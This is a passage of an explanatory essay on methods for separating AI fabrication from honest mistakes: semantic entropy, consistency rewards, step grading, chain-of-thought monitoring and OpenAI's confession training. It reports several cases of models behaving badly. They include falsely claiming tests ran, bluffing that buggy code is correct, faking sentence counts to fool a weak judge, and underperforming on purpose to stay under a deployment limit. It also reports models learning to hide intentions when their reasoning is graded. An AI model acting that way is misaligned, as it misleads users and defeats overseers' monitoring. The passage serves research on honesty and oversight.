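The match with honest mistakes is imperfect, however. A model may associate a politician with the right country and decade and use this to produce a plausible date of birth. This answer might look like recall because it draws on real knowledge of the politician, but that knowledge doesn't support the exact date, so stating it as known would still be a fabrication. Errors a model makes despite having the right answer, which Simhi and colleagues label HK+, could also look like recall if the wrong answer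 comes from another memory.

A more direct test would train a model on some false dates, leave other dates out of its training data, and check whether a probe trained on unrelated facts rates the learned false dates as true and the dates the model invents as false. It would also need cases where the model learned the right date and was then told to give a different one. Even a probe that passed might become unreliable if used in a reward, because training a model to score well on a probe may weaken the link between the score and what the model believes.

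## Checking consistency across repeated and related questions

Anyone who can use a model can check its consistency by asking it the same question again, whereas a probe requires access to the model's activations. A model that learned that the politician was born on 3 July should keep giving that date, while the answers of a model that has no date should vary, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. Consistency checks use this difference to look for invented answers without an answer key.

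### Semantic entropy

The best-known check comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Comparing the wording of answers would be misleading, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so they compare meanings:

1. Ask the question several times, with enough randomness that the model can give different answers. They used ten samples.
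2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Find each group's share of the answers, p, and add up over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

If all ten answers are 3 July, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If four answers are 3 July, three are 15 June, two are 1 January and one is 9 October, it is

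−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Ten different dates would give the maximum score for ten samples, about 2.30. The user chooses a cutoff and distrusts answers to questions that score above it. This version needs only the answers, while the standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them. The two perform about equally well.

Agreement across ten samples is limited evidence that a model's answer is settled, because a model that gives one date 90% of the time will still give it in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

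### What the original study could detect

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked one model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

In tests on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. The five sets of questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple mathematics. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687.

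The study explicitly excludes consistent errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. But its tests counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including these. The scores therefore suggest that arbitrary errors were common in these models, but they don't show how well the method separates fabrications from honest mistakes.

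When the goal is to separate honest mistakes from fabrication, it helps that entropy doesn't flag learned errors, since a sincere wrong date should have low entropy across repeated answers. But a lie can have low entropy too. If training has taught a coding assistant to say that it ran the tests, it may say so every time, even when it hasn't.

### Related questions and requests for evidence

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that also samples several responses and measures how much they disagree. In the version used in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), a second model estimates the probability that a new sample contradicts the original answer.

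Longer texts need a different approach, because a model may mention a person's family in one sample and their career in the next without being unsure about either. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The entropy scores detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

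A user can also test a claim indirectly with a related question. If a model says the politician was born on 3 July 1961, the user could ask in a new conversation how old the politician was on 1 June 1990. The answer should be 28, and a model that invented the date may well give another age. In the same conversation, the model can calculate the age from its earlier answer, so agreement there shows little. The model may also invent an excuse when challenged, as o3 did about its prime number.

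*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes chain-of-verification, in which a model checks its facts before finalising an answer. This may catch a slip, but if the model has learned a wrong date, the check could confirm it.

Asking for evidence is most useful when someone can check what the model provides. If a model claims to have found a birthday in a parish register, the user can ask for the entry and look it up. If a coding assistant says the tests passed, the user can ask for the log. Asking for details could also expose an invention that a yes-or-no question would miss. For example, an assistant might always say that it ran the tests but give a different number of tests each time. But the model can also fabricate evidence, so a plausible log is weak support unless the testing software produced it independently of the model.

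### Inventions that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

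Part of this gap follows from the definition, because answers that all agree have almost no entropy. But a score below 0.5 means the model's right answers tended to vary more than these wrong ones. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The errors that remain in larger models are therefore harder for this method to detect.

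Some self-consistent errors may be honest mistakes learned from false text. Yet when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. If most of the errors came from widespread misconceptions, we might expect more overlap. But the larger Llama model may have answered more of the questions correctly, and Tan and colleagues don't claim to have established what caused the errors. Asking a second model can help find such errors, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the first model's answer was an honest mistake or a fabrication.

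Estimates of how often models repeat false answers vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which counts responses with the same meaning, the share ranged from 39% to 99% across seven datasets. In six of the seven, the probabilities the model assigned to individual words still tended to show more uncertainty when the repeated answer was false, but the uncertainty levels for true and false answers overlapped a lot.

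Letting models admit ignorance seems to leave the hardest cases behind. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors based on various signs of uncertainty, and separated confident errors that some rewording corrected from those that none did. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors, compared with 36% of the correctable ones. (Confusingly, Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors confabulations, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary.)

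### Narrower answers after training

Post-training can make a model's answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) took questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA and asked models each one ten times. The pretrained version of Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers to 1.0% of the questions, and the post-trained version did so for 28.5%. Semantic entropy is zero when all ten answers are equivalent, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions.

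Liu traced a smaller increase in another model to direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people preferred. But Tülu 3, which was trained with both that method and RLVR, gave uniform answers to only 0.5% of questions, so the effect depends on the training recipe. The figures also depend on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's largest test, the share of questions with uniform answers was 40% under one grouping method and 79% under another.

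RLVR narrows the range of answers a model gives to a mathematics problem. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers per problem from several models before and after RLVR, and the entropy of the final answers fell in every comparison.

| Model after RLVR | Answer entropy: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
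| DAPO, 32B | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Some of this narrowing is desirable, since a model that gives the right answer more often will also vary less. The averages don't show whether wrong answers also became more repetitive. A binary correctness reward doesn't directly encourage repeating the same wrong answer, since all wrong answers score the same. In both models, the choice of each next word became less certain on average even as the final answers converged, so uncertainty about wording differs from uncertainty about the answer.

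The danger is clearer when a false claim earns more reward than an honest one. In the bluffing experiments, one code model ended up calling every buggy function correct. If asked again, it would probably repeat the bluff, and a consistency check would rate it as reliable.

### Honest answers that vary

A sincere model can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose it has conflicting information about the politician and assigns a 60% probability to 12 May and 40% to 21 May. If ten samples split six to four, the entropy is about 0.67. Stating either date as fact would overstate the model's evidence, but "probably 12 May, possibly 21 May" would be honest. The check therefore has to consider how confidently the answer is stated as well as which date it gives.

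The method can wrongly flag a correct answer when the samples differ only in detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged the correct answer. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the result can depend on the order in which the method compares the answers. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

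How much the answers vary also depends on the sampling settings. In Liu's tests, 62% of questions got uniform answers at low randomness and 38% at high randomness, so a cutoff chosen for one setting may not suit another.

### Rewarding agreement

Measuring agreement requires no answer key, so researchers have also used it as a training reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave 1 point to every response that matched it.

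This reward could train a model that invents various birthdays to invent the same one each time. Suppose that in eight attempts the model answers 3 July three times, 12 May (the true date) once, and four other dates once each. Under GRPO, each 3 July answer gets an advantage of about +1.29, and every other answer, including the correct one, gets about −0.77. If training continues until the model always answers 3 July, the semantic entropy falls from about 1.67 to 0, although the model has learned nothing about the politician.

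*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding agreement with the model's most probable answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not the answer is correct. The method therefore works best where the model already tends to be right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder problems.

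Rewarding agreement can work well at first. On two of three training sets, Shafayat and colleagues' model matched the peak accuracy of one trained on true answers. On the third, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward for agreement rose sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that this can happen because a change that pushes the model towards one answer on every problem earns reward on all of them at once, whereas learning about a particular problem earns reward only on that problem.

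A wrong answer can also become permanent early in training. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions with this reward. They counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the model's answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 settled questions. When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance in the first few samples can decide which one the model settles on.

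A good counterargument is that training updates a model on many problems at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared updates based on the most common answer with updates based on the true answer in five models. Averaged over enough mathematics problems, the two pointed in the same direction, because the errors differed between problems and largely cancelled out. In one batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the researchers estimated that the update made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those problems.

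Training on true answers still ended with higher accuracy. Wilson and colleagues also expect the cancellation to fail when many problems share a misconception, or when training repeats the same problems until their errors build up. The cancellation probably also helps less with isolated facts. Learning to solve one equation can help with another, but a model can't infer a politician's birthday from correct labels elsewhere in the batch.

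*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) trains a model to minimise semantic entropy, but warns that the model could settle on confident wrong answers. Semantic entropy would then no longer be a reliable check on that model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains models to vary their responses more, so that repeated sampling is more likely to expose uncertain answers.

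## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Most of the rewards described so far score only a model's final output. In process supervision, developers grade the steps of the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, as well as or instead of the final answer. This can check claims that an outcome-only reward ignores, so it could catch some fabrications that would otherwise get full marks.

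### How step grading works

Take the earlier question of how old a politician born on 3 July 1961 was on 1 June 1990. The answer is 28, because 1990 − 1961 is 29 and that year's birthday was still a month away. A model replies:

1. 1990 − 1961 = 28.
2. The politician had already had a birthday by 1 June, so the answer is 28.

Each step contains an error, but the errors cancel out. An outcome-only reward gives this reply a score of 1, the same as a correct solution, and GRPO can then reinforce both errors along with the answer.

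A step grader should mark down both steps. The grader is usually a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate the probability that each step is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, turns these estimates into rewards by giving each step

ln(probability that the step is correct)

If the grader gives each of the two faulty steps a 10% chance of being correct, each step gets a reward of −2.30, for a total of −4.61. Two sound steps at 95% each would total about −0.10. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the faulty solution has a 1% chance of being correct throughout and the sound one has a 90% chance. Training can also apply each reward to its own step, which discourages bad steps without discouraging good ones.

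The grader needs labelled steps to learn from, and paying people to label them is expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an alternative called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from each step several times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. These ratings still depend on outcomes, so a wrong step could get a good rating if later errors tend to cancel it. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to label the steps. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

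### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested how often a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in several ways. They trained one outcome-only version to imitate those of its own solutions that had the right final answer, and another version to imitate full solutions written by people. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each model.

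| Training method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers only, with an outcome-trained grader choosing the solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarding high scores from an outcome-trained grader, which also chooses the solution | 13.8% | 5.5% |
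| Imitation, then rewarding high scores from a step-trained grader, which also chooses the solution | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions were about equally accurate, but the outcome-only version had more errors in its reasoning. However, the checkers often disagreed. The outcome-only version's reasoning error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

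In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. It correctly answered 12, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". A reward based only on the final answer gives the model no reason to write sensible steps.

The fourth row is more surprising, because that grader had learned only from final answers. Its judgements of individual steps agreed with people's labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. A grader can therefore learn something about reasoning from outcome labels, at least in mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. But a false claim to have run tests doesn't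 make a program any more likely to fail, so outcome labels would do little to help a grader learn to spot it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared graders by how well they chose among a model's solutions. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first wrong step. A grader trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

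The step-trained grader chose a right answer 72.9% of the time on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each. An outcome-trained grader did so 63.8% of the time, and choosing the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. The two graders were trained on different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of training. Step labels therefore help a grader find right answers, but the researchers didn't use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether step grading makes a model more honest.

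### Checking sentences against sources

A grader can seldom check the steps of a factual answer by logic, but it can compare each sentence with the documents the model received. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a grader to do this for questions from a Chinese search engine. It first judges whether the documents support a sentence, then reasons about whether the sentence is true. The table gives one of their examples for each combination of the two judgments.

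| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Documents support it | Vodka can contain up to 96% alcohol | The law sets compensation for undelivered goods at three to ten times the price |
| Documents don't support it | 100 grams of ham sausage contains about 212 kcal | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms |

This comes close to separating honest mistakes from fabrications. A model that trusted its documents about the compensation law made an honest mistake, whereas the claim about cubes may be made up. But a model also has information from its training, so a sentence the documents don't support could be a sincere memory, and a model could repeat a document's claim despite having information that the claim is false.

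Ma and colleagues first trained the grader to imitate people's judgements, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, comparing three rewards. Rewarding only its verdicts on truth made it worse at both spotting false sentences and picking out the worst of several answers. Adding a smaller reward for its verdicts on support improved only its ability to pick out the worst answer. The grader improved at both tasks only when it also got an extra reward for spotting false sentences and a penalty for missing them. About 87% of the sentences were true, so without these additions a grader could get most of the reward by labelling every sentence true.

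Even the best version was weak at finding false sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34, where 1 means catching every false sentence with no false alarms. A grader trained on whole answers scored 0.26, and one trained only on whether each sentence was true scored 0.32.

The researchers then used their grader and a second one that judged usefulness to train a model that answers questions. On one test, GPT-4.1 found no false sentences in 86 out of 100 answers, up from 66. But the researchers used only the first grader's verdict on truth, so a false sentence copied from a document got the same correctness score as an invented one, even though the grader had judged them separately.

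In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), each sentence of the model's reasoning earns 1 point if the source text supports it and loses 1 if not. Models learned to collect points by adding correct sentences that contributed nothing, so the researchers also had to penalise sentences that closely repeated earlier ones.

### Provers that assess their own proofs

A model can also earn reward for judging its own work accurately. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to score them. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

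The verifier itself could also fabricate. At first, its reward depended only on matching the scores that mathematicians had given, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained another grader to check that the reported flaws existed and justified the score. With these checks in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the new grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

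The model that writes the proofs must follow each one with a critique and a score of its own. Its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the quality of its critique. Suppose the proof fails, so s is 0. If the model admits this and gives an accurate critique, it earns 0.24, while if it claims the proof is complete it earns 0. A binary correctness reward would give 0 in both cases, as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiments. A correct proof with an accurate critique earns 1, so the model has no incentive to fail on purpose.

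Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Afterwards, when it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. It could also revise a proof repeatedly using its own critiques, and it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

However, the reward favours agreement with the verifier, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, the model can earn a reward of 1 by calling the proof complete but only 0.76 by scoring it 0.

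The formula also doesn't encourage calibrated confidence. Suppose the model estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. If we ignore the quality of the critique, the term in brackets averages 0.6 for a self-score of 1, 0.5 for a self-score of 0.5, and 0.4 for a self-score of 0. The model therefore does best by giving itself a 1, even though it estimates a 40% chance that the proof will score 0.

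### Sincere and invented steps

Step grading helps most when the grader has the evidence to check a claim. In the Countdown puzzles, for instance, the grader could redo the arithmetic and penalise a false claim to have "verified" the result. A grader with a coding assistant's log could reject a false claim to have run the tests, and one with the source documents could reject a reference to a parish register that none of them mentions.

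But the grader still receives only text, so it would mark down a wrong date of birth whether the model had learned that date or made it up. Some wrong steps also look correct. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice moves a coloured ball to Bob's bag and Bob then returns one at random. The model's solution didn't account for Bob now having two balls of the same colour, and the grader accepted it. That looks like an honest mistake, but a model that had detected the error and hidden it could have written the same solution.

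A model can also learn to exploit the grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewarding steps that only look plausible can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned step grader brings back the opportunities for gaming that RLVR removed from the grading of final answers. An invented justification could then receive a higher reward than an honest admission that a step is uncertain.

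### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

If a model's chain of thought accurately described how the model reached its answer, readers could often tell whether an error was an honest mistake. Researchers call such reasoning faithful, a different sense of the word from being faithful to a document. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that a model does most of its reasoning in its activations and may not write it down.

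Models sometimes make up their reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had invented a plausible argument for an answer it had been given. The researchers could detect this in its activations but not in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions reduced accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their explanations and justified whichever option they had chosen.

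A common test adds a misleading hint to a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in almost nine cases out of ten. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models admitted relying on hints less than 20% of the time. The results may differ because the studies used different models and hints, or because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

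A model that doesn't mention a hint isn't always concealing it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the reasoning may be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for writing it. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews. On other questions, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing long afterwards. A chain of thought is therefore likely to reveal more about how a model reached a hard proof than about how it produced a birthday, which it can recall or invent without writing any steps.

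Even incomplete reasoning can be useful evidence. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact. Most reasoning models suspected early on that the question was unsolvable, but they seldom abstained. When a model writes down such a suspicion but still answers confidently, the error is hard to excuse as an honest mistake.

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful for most practical purposes, as long as a reader can use it to identify important aspects of what the model does. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult questions, though the test doesn't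 cover models that are deliberately evasive.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports similar results from 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning detected misbehaviour and other properties much better than one that saw only actions and answers. It did poorly on a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. This weakness matters here because wanting to please the user is one reason a model might give an answer it has no basis for.

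### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

OpenAI's explanation for these results is that ordinary reinforcement learning favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer and doesn't penalise anything the model writes along the way. A model can then write that it doesn't know a date without losing reward for that sentence. If a grader penalised the sentence, the model might learn to leave it out and still invent the date.

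*CoT Monitoring*, also from OpenAI, reports that light grading of the reasoning improved models but heavy grading taught them to hide their intentions. This is a strong reason not to use step grading on all of a model's reasoning. A developer can instead grade only the explanation or proof that the user receives and leave the earlier reasoning ungraded, but then can't directly correct errors in that reasoning.

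Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning, for instance if developers repeatedly use it to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning became less informative over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but says much larger runs could have a different effect.

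Developers can also grade the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers should go further and train the reasoning to carry more information about the output. Their method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It made the reasoning more useful for predicting unsafe behaviour. But reasoning can predict an answer without showing where the answer came from. If a model writes "the date is 3 July" before answering "3 July", the reasoning predicts the answer, but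 a reader still can't tell whether the model recalled the date or invented it.

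## Rewarding a separate report of what went wrong

Developers who leave a model's reasoning ungraded can still ask the model afterwards where its answer fell short, and reward it for an accurate reply. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such reports, which they call confessions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains the method.

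### How confession training works

The model first answers the user as usual. A further message then asks for a report on that answer, which must contain:

1. every instruction, constraint and objective the answer should have met, including implied ones
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A second model, the judge, scores the report on the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of uncertainties. The answer has its own reward, which the report cannot affect.

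For example, the coding assistant that falsely says it ran the tests still scores 1 if its program works. If it then reports that it never ran them, it keeps that 1 and also earns the reward for an honest report. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

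According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confession training 25% of the time, on different examples from the ordinary training.

The judge doesn't need a label for whether the answer broke an instruction, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as to honesty tests. This makes the model less likely to learn to confess only when a situation looks like a test.

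### What the model confessed

The researchers tested the model on tasks unlike those it was trained on, many of them designed to provoke faults such as hallucination, cheating or deliberately poor performance. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed, so a model that broke instructions in only 4% of cases would have a slightly lower rate even if it never confessed.

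*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, gives a breakdown for five hallucination tests, as shares of all answers.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the rest. On these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. But about a fifth of its confessions were false, so a confession is a useful warning rather than proof. The model confessed to at least half of its faults in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

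Much of this honesty may come simply from asking the question. The model admitted many more violations in its confessions than in its main answers. When the Claude models described earlier had used restricted information, nearly all of them also admitted it in reply to a follow-up message.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, its reports were mostly accurate even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective. Before training, it might have said it was unsure whether the misbehavior had occurred.

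One test showed an apparent decline. In it, the model was told that the developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the missed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. These reports are accurate about the errors but omit the motive, which would show that the errors weren't honest mistakes.

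### Why the truth may be easier to tell

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that can fool the judge of its answers usually won't learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession's reward.

Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a program written to trick the grader has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. When the model writes its report, it could deny cheating and again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Or it could admit the trick and show how it worked, which is much easier than solving the task. If the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

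The judge's job is also easier when the model confesses, because checking one reported fault is simpler than finding every possible fault in a long program.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The researchers asked the model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer wrong counts in the answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the model became more honest in them, eventually confessing to nearly all of its wrong counts.

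In the chef example, the model wrote in its reasoning that its counts "may not be exact", but it then labelled the sentences with exact counts. That makes the labels fabrications by the definition used here. In its confession, the model wrote that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

The argument fails if the judge can't reliably recognise an honest report. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement in a way that is hard to explain. If its report lists only a few trivial faults, the judge has a 2% chance of noticing the omission. If the report explains the tampering, the judge has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it and marking the report as inaccurate. The reward then favours hiding the tampering, which succeeds 98% of the time, over explaining it, which succeeds 90% of the time.

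Rewarding a separate report also raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a report that says what the judge would believe can score at least as well as a true one. Developers could give the judge more computing power or penalise serious omissions more heavily. These changes should help with crude tricks, which are easy to demonstrate, but it is less clear that they would help with faults the judge can't understand even after an explanation.

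### Errors the model doesn't know about

A model can't honestly confess an error it is unaware of. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

This limit could help separate honest mistakes from fabrications. Suppose again that the politician's birthday is 12 May and the model answers 3 July. The outcome-only reward is the same whether the model made up the date or learned the wrong one in training. In the first case, an honest report would admit that the model had no basis for its answer, while in the second it would say that the model answered correctly as far as it knew.

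The difference is informative only if the reports are honest. A model that doesn't confess may be sincerely mistaken or may be hiding something. A confession also doesn't show that the model knew its answer was wrong when it gave it, since the model may have noticed the error only while writing the report. For example, it might check its arithmetic for the first time when asked to confess and find an honest mistake.

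Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that some test models had been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no such training, admitted to the traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of the admissions about citations may have been accurate, since ordinary models do invent them, but accuracy is less likely to explain the admissions across all four traits.

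A judge with an answer key could make confessions less useful for distinguishing honest mistakes from fabrication. It would lower the score of a sincere report about the learned date because the date is wrong. The model would then get more reward for predicting the judge's verdict than for reporting what it believed.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may be better able than an outside monitor to report its own errors, because it can draw on the activations behind its answer while it writes the confession. They haven't tested how much this helps. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites encouraging evidence from other experiments, in which models explained their own computations better than other models could.

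However, with a fixed format, a model may answer honestly about the objectives on its list and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. Its ordinary reasoning might reveal such a problem. In OpenAI's tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. These tests weren't ideal for confessions, because being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily a fault.

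### Was there any dishonesty to correct?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questions whether confession training made the model more honest. The training tasks may have tempted the model to misbehave in its answers, but they gave it no particular reason to lie in a report afterwards. If its reports were already honest, the training had little dishonesty to correct. He also found it hard to tell whether training did meaningfully better than prompting a model without this training to confess.

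Marks at first suggested that the model might only have learned what the training judge rewarded. The OpenAI researchers replied that the tests used different tasks and a different judge from those in training. The test judge checked whether the report described one particular fault, such as answering questions incorrectly. Marks corrected his account and dropped this explanation. He then guessed that training had made the reports more thorough, without necessarily making them more honest.

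The researchers accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that they hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, and that GPT-5 Thinking confessed well without being trained to. When they checked the untrained model's missed confessions, none looked intentional. They still saw an improvement after a fairly small amount of training, and didn't rule out that some of the improvement came from greater honesty.

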